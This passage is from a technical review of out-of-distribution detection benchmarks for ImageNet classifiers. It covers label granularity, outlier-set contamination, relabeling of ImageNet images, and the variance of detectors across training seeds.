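| k-nearest neighbors | 50.3 | 75.4 | 74.7 | 98.0 |
| ASH | 52.1 | 69.3 | 76.6 | 97.2 |

When the labels merge breeds, all 15 methods in the study, including five that change the training, score between 50.0% and 53.0% at detecting a new breed, which is close to chance. When the labels keep breeds separate, most of the methods score about 70% to 76% on the same task, so the choice of labels matters far more than the choice of detector.

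This bears on what counts as an outlier. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* uses the example of a cat-and-dog classifier and counts breeds missing from its training set as out-of-distribution. The experiment suggests that ordinary detectors could not find such images. An unfamiliar breed is a fair test for ImageNet-1K, which has more than 100 breed classes, but Long and colleagues argue that it would be unfair for CIFAR-10, which has a single dog class.

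The separate-breed classifier was trained only on dogs, yet it flags non-dogs very well. Long and colleagues explain that a teapot has no breed features and so lands far from every breed, and they think this is why detectors do so well on far outliers in general. The merged classifier is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was also trained on 99 non-dog classes, and an unfamiliar object may resemble one of them.

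When Long and colleagues merged ImageNet-1K classes into their parent categories, using the same images, the best AUROC fell overall, and so did the linear probe's. This need not contradict Huang and Li, who found that detection gets harder as classes are added, because their experiment widened the range of things the classifier had to recognize, while merging labels keeps the range the same and removes detail from the labels.

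### Grading outliers by content and style

Most outlier sets differ from ImageNet in both content and appearance, so a single score can't show which difference a detector responds to. One way around this is to measure both differences for every image. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that there is no exact point at which an image becomes an outlier, and that a benchmark should measure the degree of shift.

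Their measure uses CLIP. They wrote captions that vary either the subject or the style, such as "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a car" and "a sketch of a dog", and used them to learn a rotation of CLIP's vectors that puts the subject in the first half of the numbers and the style in the second. Because CLIP places captions and images in the same space, this rotation also separates subject from style in images. A new image's semantic shift is its distance, in the first half, to the closest ImageNet-1K image. Its covariate shift is the corresponding distance in the second half.

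Long and colleagues sorted ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of each shift, which gives 64 subsets, and tested each subset against ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50. For most detectors AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest level of semantic shift to the highest. They also fitted a straight line for each detector. The slopes, in AUROC points per level, are:

| Detector | Semantic shift | Covariate shift |
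|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbors | +6.64 | −2.18 |
| Maximum softmax | +5.59 | −1.95 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 |

GradNorm hardly responds to content, which leads Long and colleagues to suspect that it uses low-level cues that CLIP doesn't register.

The negative slopes in the last column are surprising because they mean that new classes became harder to detect as their style moved away from ImageNet's. Long and colleagues call the effect small, but for softmax, a slope of −1.95 points per level adds up to about 14 points over the whole range. They suggest that an unusual style disturbs the features needed to detect the new content.

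ImageNet-21K contains few drastic styles, so the study also used a text-to-image model to generate images of ImageNet-21K classes, with style templates such as "papercut" and "constructivist". Many detectors did better on these images as the style became more extreme. The effect of style on detection is therefore not linear, because a moderate change hides the new content while a drastic one triggers the detector by itself.

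The lowest level of semantic shift contains images whose label is new but whose content is practically the same as an existing class, such as "African bush elephant" when ImageNet-1K has "African elephant". A good detector should accept these images, so the 40-point rise is partly due to images wrongly labeled as outliers at this level.

### New classes with the same look

A second approach is to build an outlier set that differs from ImageNet only in content. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, drew 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, which has the same origin as ImageNet-1K. They first removed every class above or below an ImageNet-1K class in the WordNet hierarchy, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the ImageNet class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones and does not record, for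 instance, that cattle are herbivores.

Some of the remaining classes differed from ImageNet-1K classes only in name. Nearly every "aqualung" picture shows a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet-1K class, and a viola looks like a violin unless the two are side by side. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand and another six removing mislabeled images. The finished set includes classes as varied as fried eggs and capacitors.

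Researchers compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of known classes. ImageNet-R has covariate shift but no semantic shift, while ImageNet-OOD has semantic shift with little covariate shift. They divided each collection into 100 subsets by distance to the closest ImageNet-1K image, measured with a network trained without labels on a different photo collection. At equal distance, the detectors energy, ViM and ReAct flagged renditions of known classes more readily than photographs of new ones.

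For example, zooming an ostrich photograph did not change the classifier's prediction, but when Yang and colleagues ranked the photograph's scores among those of the ImageNet-OOD images, its rank fell by 38.4% for ViM and 39.6% for ReAct.

They then tested nine detectors on 13 network architectures. On ImageNet-OOD, the newer detectors were only slightly better than maximum softmax. This agrees with the small gains on OpenOOD's near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and weakens the idea that detectors lag there only because nobody designed them for those sets. The newer detectors' strength seems to be detecting images with an unfamiliar appearance.

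The two studies appear to disagree, since most detectors in the graded benchmark responded far more to content than to style. The range of styles explains much of the difference. ImageNet-21K photographs vary modestly in style, while ImageNet-R includes paintings and toys. Detectors responded to the generated "papercut" images as they did to ImageNet-R. The graded benchmark also includes animals and plants, which Yang and colleagues left out.

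Image-text models also have more trouble detecting near outliers. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested CLIP ViT-B/16 on outlier sets with new content. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, MCM accepted 79.67% of NINCO and 80.98% of ImageNet-OOD. With the same encoder, it accepted an average of about 43% on the four-set benchmark.

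Liang and colleagues' score, LogitGap, subtracts the average of the other high logits from the highest one. It lowered the average FPR95 over NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-O from 78.83% to 75.18%, which still leaves three in four outliers undetected. When they cut the training classes to 100 ImageNet classes, only 50.03% of NINCO images were still misclassified as in-distribution with MCM, since the images are much less "near" to a classifier with fewer classes.

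### The full-spectrum test

A detector that reacts to an unfamiliar look will also reject known classes when their images look unusual. The full-spectrum benchmark tests for this by adding more ID images to the ordinary ImageNet photographs used in the standard benchmark. It adds 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, covering 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and all of ImageNet-R (renditions such as paintings) and ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of the same classes). A detector does worse on this benchmark if it gives a painted retriever a lower ID score than a photograph of a giraffe, which is OOD.

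AUROC on the near sets falls by more than ten points for most methods:

| Detector | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.02 | 60.79 | 15.23 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 12.57 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 10.26 |
| MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 | 6.68 |

SHE scores an image by comparing its features with those of the training images in each class. MOS drops the least of all the methods, starting below softmax and ending more than five points above it. Zhang and colleagues credit its two-level hierarchy of classes. MOS only checks whether an image fits some broad group, and a painted retriever still looks like an animal even if it no longer looks like a particular breed.

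Detection of far outliers degrades less in this test. GradNorm's far AUROC falls 6.76 points, from 90.25% to 83.49%. When outliers are compared with known classes in altered styles, a texture or a plant can still score below many cartoons of those classes, but an unfamiliar animal in an ordinary photograph often scores above them.

Besides the point that a blurry dog is still a dog, Zhang and colleagues defend the test on practical grounds. Systems usually decline to answer when a detector flags an image, so a detector that rejects altered images discards answers the classifier would have gotten right. Long and colleagues' comparison in the standard setting supports this concern. The energy score separates ImageNet-R, which includes cartoons of known things, from ordinary ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 87.2%, but manages only 79.5% on NINCO, which contains photographs of unknown things.

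The objection is that the classifier often mislabels altered images. The ResNet-50's accuracy drops from 76.18% on the standard ID images to 54.35% on the full-spectrum ones, so a perfect detector would have to accept the 46% that the classifier gets wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a driving system that learned to recognize cars by day. At night the objects are familiar but the system is less reliable, so its operator would want a warning.

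In another experiment that supports this view, Long and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 300 kinds of objects in five visual styles from the DomainNet collection, then tested it on the same kinds of objects in a sixth style.

| Unseen style | Objects labeled correctly (%) | Softmax AUROC for the new style (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick line drawings | 14.5 | 80.4 |
| Infographics | 21.9 | 76.2 |
| Clip art | 61.7 | 53.0 |

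The detector flagged images in the styles that the classifier couldn't recognize, and mostly didn't flag images in the one style the classifier could recognize. Three styles are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that some of the "errors" in a full-spectrum test are useful warnings.

Researchers have not settled which images should count as outliers. Liang and colleagues treat ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, as outliers, along with ImageNet-Sketch and a collection of difficult photographs called ImageNet-A. A detector that rejects a cartoon dog therefore gains points in their test but loses points in Zhang and colleagues' test.

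Wang and colleagues propose a compromise called outlier-aware accuracy. An accepted image counts as correct if the classifier names the right class, and a rejected image counts as correct if the classifier would have gotten it wrong. Under this rule, a detector should keep a cartoon dog that the classifier recognizes and reject one that it doesn't. Averaged over all thresholds, outlier-aware accuracy is nearly the same for softmax (0.661), the maximum logit (0.658) and the energy score (0.655). Their AUROCs for flagging ImageNet-R are 80.53%, 86.71% and 87.04%, so the energy score's stronger reaction to style does not give it a higher outlier-aware accuracy.

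## How many benchmark images are wrongly labelled as outliers or as ImageNet classes?

Hay is an ImageNet-1K class, so if a benchmark counts a photograph of hay as an outlier, a detector that correctly accepts it loses points. Photographs containing ImageNet-1K objects are common in some of the standard outlier sets. For *In or Out?*, the paper that introduced NINCO, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) drew about 400 random images from each of 11 outlier sets and searched them by eye for ImageNet-1K objects, including any in the background. They left unclear images out of the calculation.

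| Outlier set | Benchmark | Images with an ImageNet object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Four-set | 59.5 |
| SSB-hard | OpenOOD, near | 41.6 |
| Textures, all 47 patterns | Four-set | 25.6 |
| Textures, 43 patterns | OpenOOD, far | 20.0 |
| OpenImage-O | OpenOOD, far | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist | Both | 2.5 |

With samples of this size, the figure for Places could be off by about five percentage points either way. Two sets from the first version of OpenOOD also had high rates of wrong labels, at 57.0% for Species and 20.2% for ImageNet-O.

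The audit did not include SUN, the fourth set in the benchmark. SUN's categories largely match those of Places, so it may be similarly contaminated.

### How ImageNet objects get into outlier sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, a whole category of the outlier set matches an ImageNet class or falls within one. For example, Places has a hayfield category, and hay is an ImageNet class. Corn fields show corn, most underwater scenes show a coral reef or a scuba diver, and most ocean scenes show a seashore, all of which are also ImageNet classes. Huang and Li chose their categories by name, and "hayfield" is not an ImageNet class name.

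Incidental contamination occurs when an image from a valid outlier category also contains an ImageNet object. A picture from the category sky may show a plane, a picture of a table knife may show a plate, and images in the Textures category striped often show zebras. Removing categories can't fix this. The 43-pattern version of Textures leaves out bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled, which match the ImageNet classes bubble, honeycomb, spider web and spiral, but a fifth of its images still contain an ImageNet object.

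Sets drawn from ImageNet-21K also contain labelling errors because its labels overlap in ways that the WordNet hierarchy doesn't record. In WordNet, "police dog" is neither a parent nor a child of any other dog class, but most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class. The Semantic Shift Benchmark, the source of SSB-hard, counts rainbow lorikeets as new even though ImageNet-1K has a lorikeet class.

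### Why a better detector can score worse

Bitterwolf and colleagues compare a ResNet-50 with a stronger vision transformer. Both use the maximum softmax probability as their score, and both accept 95% of ImageNet images at a threshold of 38%. One photograph from Places shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and pole is an ImageNet class. The vision transformer recognizes the pole with high confidence and accepts the image, which the benchmark counts as an error. The ResNet-50 doesn't recognize anything, so its probability stays below 38% and the benchmark counts the rejection as correct.

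A second photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. The vision transformer accepts the image because of the oranges. The ResNet-50 wrongly predicts "squirrel monkey", but with such low confidence that it rejects the image and is again scored as correct.

Whether the second case should count as an error is debatable. Under the usual definition, the image is in-distribution because it shows an orange. But a user who wants to know whether the classifier can name the main subject would prefer a warning. The audit's strict rule therefore gives a higher contamination rate than a rule based on the main subject would. The same doubt doesn't apply to pictures of a hayfield or a coral reef, where the ImageNet class is the main subject. The paper doesn't report how much of the contamination is of each kind.

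### What a perfect detector would score

The audit makes it possible to estimate the FPR95 of a detector that makes no mistakes about content. Suppose it rejects every Places image without an ImageNet object, and treats the others like ordinary ImageNet images, accepting 95% of them. Its FPR95 on Places would then be

0.595 × 95% + 0.405 × 0% = 56.5%

MOS reported 49.54% on Places in 2021, which is better than this supposedly perfect result. The estimate depends on three assumptions:

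- The sample represents the whole set. With a margin of five points either way, the result ranges from about 52% to 61%.
- Unclear images divide in the same way as clear ones. They made up 6.7% of the Places sample. If all of them were true outliers, the result would be 52.7%.
- The detector accepts ImageNet objects in Places as often as it accepts ImageNet's own test images.

An error in just one of the first two assumptions is not enough to explain the MOS result, but errors in both could be. The third assumption is the weakest, because ImageNet photographs usually show their object prominently, whereas the pole by the desert road is a minor detail.

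Other results on Places are too low for sampling error to explain. Voyager, the method that chooses CLIP layers for each image, has an FPR95 of 21.88%, so it accepted at most 37% of the images that contain an ImageNet object (21.88 / 59.5). Some of its rejections may be reasonable, as with the flying fox. Others probably happen because a wide landscape looks unlike a typical ImageNet photograph, whatever it contains.

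The same calculation gives 24.3% for Textures and 2.4% for iNaturalist. The perfect detector would average 20.8% over the four sets if SUN were clean, and 34.9% if SUN were as contaminated as Places. The best averages reported on the benchmark are lower than both, at 17.02% for Catalyst on a ResNet-50 and 17.51% for CLIP with invented labels. Below about 20%, a lower average is therefore not clear evidence that a detector is better at telling whether an image contains an ImageNet object.

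AUROC has a similar ceiling. On SSB-hard, a perfect detector would rank the 58.4% of images that are true outliers correctly and the other 41.6% at chance, for an AUROC of 79.2%. SCALE reaches 77.2% on a ResNet-50. Long and colleagues trained a linear probe that reaches 96.8%, far above the ceiling. Part of the probe's lead may come from learning the set's labeling errors, for example that a rainbow lorikeet counts as an outlier and other lorikeets do not.

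### Scores on the cleaned images

Bitterwolf and colleagues also removed the contaminated and unclear images from their samples and retested the detectors. For a vision transformer on Places, FPR95 fell from 59.5% to 39.9% with maximum softmax and from 58.3% to 32.0% with the Mahalanobis detector. The gap between the two detectors grew from 1.2 to 7.9 points.

The removed images had hidden most of this difference. The four figures imply that the transformer accepted about 71% of the removed images with softmax and 74% with Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis was better at rejecting true outliers, but it was also slightly better at accepting ImageNet objects, which the benchmark counted as errors when the images were labelled as outliers. On Species, more than 85% of the "outliers" that a strong detector accepted contained an ImageNet object, so most of its supposed errors were correct decisions.

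Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with EVA-02, a much stronger classifier. The table gives the lowest FPR95 among their 21 detectors on each full set and on its cleaned sample.

| Outlier set | Full set (%) | Cleaned sample (%) | Images in cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 25.3 | 9.2 | 153 |
| SSB-easy | 30.0 | 7.3 | 151 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1 | 24.0 | 208 |
| Textures | 21.2 | 9.7 | 288 |
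| OpenImage-O | 5.8 | 4.3 | 368 |
| iNaturalist | 1.2 | 0.5 | 383 |

The best detector can differ between the two columns, and picking the best of 21 on a small sample somewhat overstates the result. The 9.2% on Places is 14 images. Still, the largest drops are on sets the audit found heavily contaminated, and results on the two cleanest sets barely change.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark's easy and hard groups were meant to show that new classes are harder to detect when they resemble the training classes. On the full sets, the groups differ by only 3.1 points. The audit found ImageNet objects in 53.4% of the easy group, more than in the hard one. After cleaning, the difference is 16.7 points, so contamination had hidden most of the effect of similarity.

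### How NINCO was built

The cleaned samples contain only a few hundred images, and their mix of content depends on what the original set contained. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They rejected automatic filtering because a program that could remove every ImageNet object from a difficult set would already have solved the detection problem.

They first chose 64 classes, of which 35 come from Species, seven from a food collection and three from Places. The rest come from several object collections, iNaturalist and other websites. They looked for varied and difficult classes instead of choosing at random, since there is no list of all the things a classifier might encounter.

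Each outlier class had to fall outside every reasonable reading of every ImageNet label. The Sumatran orangutan was not allowed. ImageNet's orangutan class carries the scientific name of the Bornean species, but its other names include plain "orangutan". The northern elephant seal was allowed because it differs from a sea lion in several ways, including its lack of external ears.

They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. Because nobody can easily keep 1,000 classes in mind, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions next to each image. They removed any image in which an ImageNet object was even partly visible, any doubtful image, and any image that didn't show the intended subject, such as a photograph of animal tracks. This left 5,879 images. The predictions can help a person notice an object, but any object that both the model and the person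 missed would remain.

The classes also show which outliers a detector misses. A vision transformer with the Mahalanobis detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 91% of cat-faced spiders. It also accepted 84% of donuts, usually as bagels, though people can easily tell the two apart. It accepted none of the California pitcher plants. NINCO's average depends heavily on which 64 classes it includes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting results for every class.

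Detectors rank differently on NINCO than on the older sets. For one vision transformer, the best detector changed from ViM to Mahalanobis, and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. Part of this change may come from the different content of the sets rather than from cleaning.

### ImageNet images that show no ImageNet class

The in-distribution images have labelling errors too. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the validation images and found that recent classifiers had improved less than the original labels suggested. In a larger effort, described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images and draw boxes around the objects. The annotators worked on groups of related classes and could consult suggestions from computer models.

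About 12% of the original labels are wrong, and a third of the images contain objects from more than one class. Most of the labeling errors don't matter for outlier detection. For example, one snake labeled as a Saharan horned viper is actually a sidewinder, but both are ImageNet classes, so the image is still in-distribution.

The errors that matter are images with no ImageNet object, and Volkov and colleagues count 1,886 of them (3.8%). Their rule is less strict than the NINCO audit's because annotators labeled only objects that stand out at first sight. An image with a tiny ImageNet object in the background could count as having none, so the 3.8% can't be compared directly with the 59.5% for Places.

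Rozumnyi and colleagues started from a larger pool of 2,597 images to which the relabeling had assigned no class. Annotators had marked 474 of these as showing no ImageNet class and 2,123 as uncertain. This pool is probably larger because it includes the uncertain images and because the relabeling was still under revision.

For every image in the pool, two new annotators worked separately with five kinds of evidence:

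- a description of the image by the language model GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that an image-text model ranked closest
- the classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label

If the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and the image received a label only if all three agreed. An image counted as an outlier only if it showed something the annotators could name and had no ImageNet object anywhere in it.

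| Earlier mark | Images | Confirmed outliers | Contain an ImageNet object | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Of the images that trained annotators had marked as having no ImageNet class, 42% contained an ImageNet object. The stricter rule may explain some of these reversals, but they also suggest that a single visual check, including the one in the NINCO audit, has a considerable error rate.

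The 655 confirmed outliers make up 1.3% of the validation set, too few to change ordinary benchmark scores much. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 50,000 images rejects 2,500. A perfect detector would reject all 655 outliers and only 1,845 real ImageNet images, which is 3.7% of the real images instead of the intended 5%, so its threshold would be slightly too lenient. The best current detectors reject only about a third of the outliers, so the effect is even smaller.

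### Fi-ImageNet-1k as a test

The 655 images form a new outlier set, Fi-ImageNet-1k. They show 522 different things, and 58% of the images show animals. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested how well detectors separate this set from the 48,365 validation images that were neither confirmed outliers nor ambiguous. The table gives FPR95 for the best and worst model in each family, using each model's best detector where there was a choice.

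| Model family | Best model (%) | Worst model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight classifiers trained on ImageNet labels | 64.4 | 80.2 |
| Eight image-text models, class names only | 71.8 | 87.0 |
| The same, with negative labels from WordNet | 68.9 | 80.2 |
| The same, with negative labels from GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 73.4 |
| The same, with the outliers' true names | 6.0 | 33.6 |

The 64.4% comes from a linear classifier on the features of DINOv3-7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter network trained on unlabeled images. EVA-02 is close behind at 65.0%. With the same choice of 21 detectors, EVA-02 has an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. Tests of 22 more classifiers gave no result below 64.4%.

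The set is so hard for two main reasons. First, its images closely resemble ImageNet classes. Of the 655 images, 358 show a close relative of the original label, such as a tayra labeled as a weasel or a diesel locomotive labeled as an electric one. The other 297 include looser mistakes, such as a cloudy sky labeled as wool. Second, the images come from the same collection process as the other validation images, so differences in style or image quality are of little use to a detector.

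The results for image-text models help to separate these causes. NegLabel picks the WordNet words least similar to the ImageNet class names, so its list is unlikely to include "tayra". To fill this gap, Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for 20 easily confused categories for each ImageNet class, which lowered the average FPR95 of the eight models from 74.6% to 58.6%. With the outliers' true names as negative labels, FPR95 was 13.8%, so the models' image vectors contain most of the information needed to detect the outliers. Users can't know these names in advance, so 13.8% is a best case that they could not achieve in practice.

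The GPT-5.4 list works less well on distant outliers. On the iNaturalist plants, the same eight models averaged 40.4% with the GPT-5.4 list and 1.2% with the WordNet list. Combining the lists gave 5.2% on the plants and 58.8% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, almost as good as the better list on each.

### Small size and selection

With 655 images, an FPR95 of 65.0% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the difference from NINCO is far too large to be due to chance. To check the effect of size, Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 other outlier sets. For each outlier set, the average FPR95 over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the full-set result. But 655 images are too few to rank the leading detectors, since the best two differ by at most 2.6 points on each of the eight classifiers.

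The selection of the images limits the result more than their number does. People confirmed each image as an example of an ImageNet class when they built the dataset, so every outlier in the set is one that someone once mistook for an ImageNet object. The set is therefore a good test of detection at the boundary between classes, but the 64.4% figure is a poor guide to how often a detector would miss the outliers that a deployed classifier usually receives. The set also excludes the 980 ambiguous images, which might have been harder or easier.

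ImageNet's training images came from a similar process and probably contain similar mistakes. If some training images labeled "weasel" show tayras, a classifier learns to classify tayras as weasels, and a detector built on it is unlikely to reject them. Part of the high error rate would then come from the training labels. The training labels can't be the whole explanation, because the image-text models never trained on ImageNet labels and do no better when given only the class names.

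GPT-5.4 wrote descriptions that helped the annotators decide which images had a clear identity, and it also supplied the negative labels that gave the lowest error rates. If the annotators more often kept images that GPT-5.4 could name, its labels may perform somewhat better on this set than they would on outliers chosen without its help.

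## How much do results change from one training run to the next?

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues give standard deviations over three training runs for the smaller benchmarks but none for ImageNet-1K, because there they test post-hoc detectors on only one ready-made network of each type from torchvision, a public library of trained models. For detectors that need special training, they used the original authors' checkpoints where they could and otherwise trained the torchvision ResNet-50 for 30 more epochs, once.

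Training runs of the same code differ in their random starting weights and the random order of the images. Two runs can classify ImageNet images equally well but respond differently to outliers, because training doesn't specify how the network should handle them.

### Three runs on ImageNet-200

The OpenOOD results with repeated runs that come closest to ImageNet-1K are on ImageNet-200, which has the same outlier sets but only 200 training classes. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times and scored every post-hoc detector on the same three networks. The table shows the mean AUROC and standard deviation for four of the detectors, including RankFeat, which deletes the strongest component from an image's feature maps before computing the energy score.

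| Detector | Near AUROC | 95% interval | Far AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 83.34 (SD 0.06) | ± 0.15 | 90.13 (SD 0.09) | ± 0.22 |
| ASH | 82.38 (SD 0.19) | ± 0.47 | 93.90 (SD 0.27) | ± 0.67 |
| ReAct | 81.87 (SD 0.98) | ± 2.43 | 92.31 (SD 0.56) | ± 1.39 |
| RankFeat | 56.92 (SD 1.59) | ± 3.95 | 38.22 (SD 3.85) | ± 9.56 |

A 95% interval for a mean over n runs is the mean plus or minus t × SD / √n, where SD is the standard deviation and t depends on n. With three runs, t is 4.30, so the interval extends 2.48 standard deviations on each side of the mean. With five runs it extends 1.24, and with ten it extends 0.72. Three runs give wide intervals because the standard deviation is a rough estimate. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be from about half to six times the estimate.

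ReAct's near AUROC is therefore 81.87 ± 2.4, or 79.4% to 84.3%. This range includes softmax's 83.34%, so the interval alone doesn't show that ReAct is worse. RankFeat's far AUROC has a much wider interval, but even its upper end, 47.8%, is below chance.

The variation between training runs depends strongly on the detector. ReAct's near-OOD standard deviation is 16 times that of softmax on the same three networks, so a single error bar for all ImageNet-200 results would be misleading.

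### Ten networks trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K

In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five ResNet-50 and five DenseNet-121 networks from scratch on the full 1,000 classes, changing only the random seed. They trained each network for 90 epochs with PyTorch's standard training script, then tested six post-hoc detectors on the four-set benchmark.

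The networks have almost the same accuracy on the ImageNet validation images, from 74.65% to 74.86% for the ResNets and from 74.25% to 74.46% for the DenseNets. FPR95 varies much more. The table gives its mean and standard deviation over the five ResNet-50 networks, in percent. In the last column, the standard deviation is computed from each network's average over the four sets.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Four-set average |
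|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 56.86 ± 1.76 | 70.75 ± 0.55 | 72.65 ± 0.25 | 68.01 ± 1.48 | 67.07 ± 0.74 |
| ODIN | 54.09 ± 1.52 | 59.67 ± 0.75 | 63.73 ± 0.79 | 55.95 ± 1.69 | 58.36 ± 0.81 |
| Energy | 57.14 ± 1.45 | 57.78 ± 1.05 | 62.56 ± 0.64 | 54.18 ± 1.72 | 57.92 ± 0.94 |
| GradNorm | 56.87 ± 4.22 | 64.23 ± 2.37 | 72.42 ± 1.49 | 60.02 ± 2.96 | 63.38 ± 2.53 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.74 ± 1.01 | 96.84 ± 0.39 | 96.29 ± 0.37 | 43.02 ± 7.89 | 83.22 ± 2.19 |
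| RankFeat | 86.08 ± 8.22 | 82.25 ± 6.77 | 85.79 ± 5.13 | 63.83 ± 9.05 | 79.49 ± 6.40 |

(For RankFeat on iNaturalist, the paper's own summary gives a mean of 87.91%, but its five individual results average 86.08%.)

The softmax, ODIN and energy scores, which use only the logits, vary by about one point on the four-set average. GradNorm varies about three times as much and RankFeat seven times. Mahalanobis varies little on plants and scenes, but only because it fails on them in every run. On Textures, where it works, its FPR95 ranges from 33.87% on one network to 53.74% on another.

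The DenseNets vary more than the ResNets for most detectors:

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 58.38 ± 1.87 | 70.41 ± 0.93 | 72.70 ± 1.17 | 66.32 ± 1.29 |
| ODIN | 53.33 ± 3.14 | 58.43 ± 1.70 | 63.44 ± 1.80 | 53.51 ± 1.28 |
| Energy | 55.30 ± 3.42 | 56.13 ± 1.72 | 62.17 ± 1.65 | 51.36 ± 1.42 |
| GradNorm | 71.53 ± 3.96 | 71.25 ± 2.38 | 78.96 ± 2.38 | 65.24 ± 1.49 |
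| Mahalanobis | 91.04 ± 2.12 | 85.12 ± 1.90 | 83.89 ± 1.77 | 53.45 ± 8.17 |
| RankFeat | 63.06 ± 13.98 | 54.87 ± 17.18 | 65.86 ± 12.20 | 37.87 ± 10.59 |

RankFeat's FPR95 on plants is 46.58% on the best DenseNet and 84.70% on the worst. The two networks have nearly the same accuracy, 74.33% and 74.29%, so the difference can't be predicted from their accuracy.

AUROC varies less. Across the five ResNets, the standard deviation of the energy score's AUROC is between 0.31 and 0.66 points, depending on the outlier set. For RankFeat it is between 5.41 and 11.47 points.

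Fang and colleagues also trained three T2T-ViT-14 transformers. They conclude that the logit scores vary even less for these networks, but the evidence is weak. On plants, the standard deviation of the energy score is 2.69 points, compared with 1.45 for the ResNets, and three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well. RankFeat again varies a lot, by 3.65 to 8.87 points.

The paper explains the variation through the loss landscape, the surface formed by a network's error as its weights change. Independent runs end at different low points on this surface. All of these points have low error on ImageNet images, but the error on outliers can be high at one and low at another. This fits the numbers but doesn't explain why some detectors vary so much more than others. A likely reason is that training pushes every network's logits toward the same labels, while many arrangements of the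 features can give the same logits, so detectors that depend on the details of the arrangement change with the seed.

Fang and colleagues did not test ReAct, ASH, SCALE or ViM on ImageNet-1K, so their results don't cover the strongest detectors in the ResNet-50 comparisons. They released their trained networks, so others can test a new post-hoc detector on them without repeating the training, which took about 49 hours on four GPUs for one ResNet-50.

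### Does the order of the detectors change?

On the ResNets, the four best detectors by average FPR95 rank in the same order in all five runs: energy, ODIN, GradNorm, then softmax. Only the last two places change, with RankFeat ahead of Mahalanobis in four runs and behind in one.

Results on a single outlier set vary more from run to run. On plants, GradNorm has the lowest FPR95 of the six detectors with one ResNet (52.03%) but is worse than energy, ODIN and softmax with two others. Softmax beats the energy score on plants in three of five runs.

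On the DenseNets, RankFeat upsets the order even on the average. The table gives average FPR95 over the four sets for each network.

| Network | Maximum softmax | Energy | GradNorm | RankFeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7 | 57.6 | 73.4 | 66.3 |
| 2 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 69.3 | 44.2 |
| 3 | 67.0 | 55.4 | 70.1 | 53.4 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 56.6 | 71.3 | 70.2 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 57.4 | 74.5 | 43.1 |

RankFeat beats the energy score by 14 points on network 5 but loses by almost 14 on network 4, so a researcher who tested only one of these networks could report a large lead for either method. Over all five networks, RankFeat leads by 0.8 points on average, but the 95% interval for that lead runs from about −14 to +16, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better.

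The other three detectors rank in the same order throughout. GradNorm is worse than softmax on all five DenseNets but better on all five ResNets, so this reversal comes from the architecture, not the seed.

### Averaging several networks

If results depend on the seed, one remedy is to combine networks trained with different seeds. Fang and colleagues averaged the logits or features of up to four networks and computed the detection score from the average. For the energy score on ResNet-50, the mean FPR95 over the four OOD sets fell from 57.9% with one network to 52.7% with four. RankFeat on DenseNet-121 improved most, from 55.4% to 37.7%, while Mahalanobis on ResNet-50 did not improve.

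The reported standard deviations also shrink, for instance from 13.98 to 5.41 points for RankFeat on plants. Part of this drop is an artifact, because each figure for four networks comes from three random selections out of the same five networks. Any two selections of four share at least three networks, so their results would be similar even if four new networks gave quite different results.

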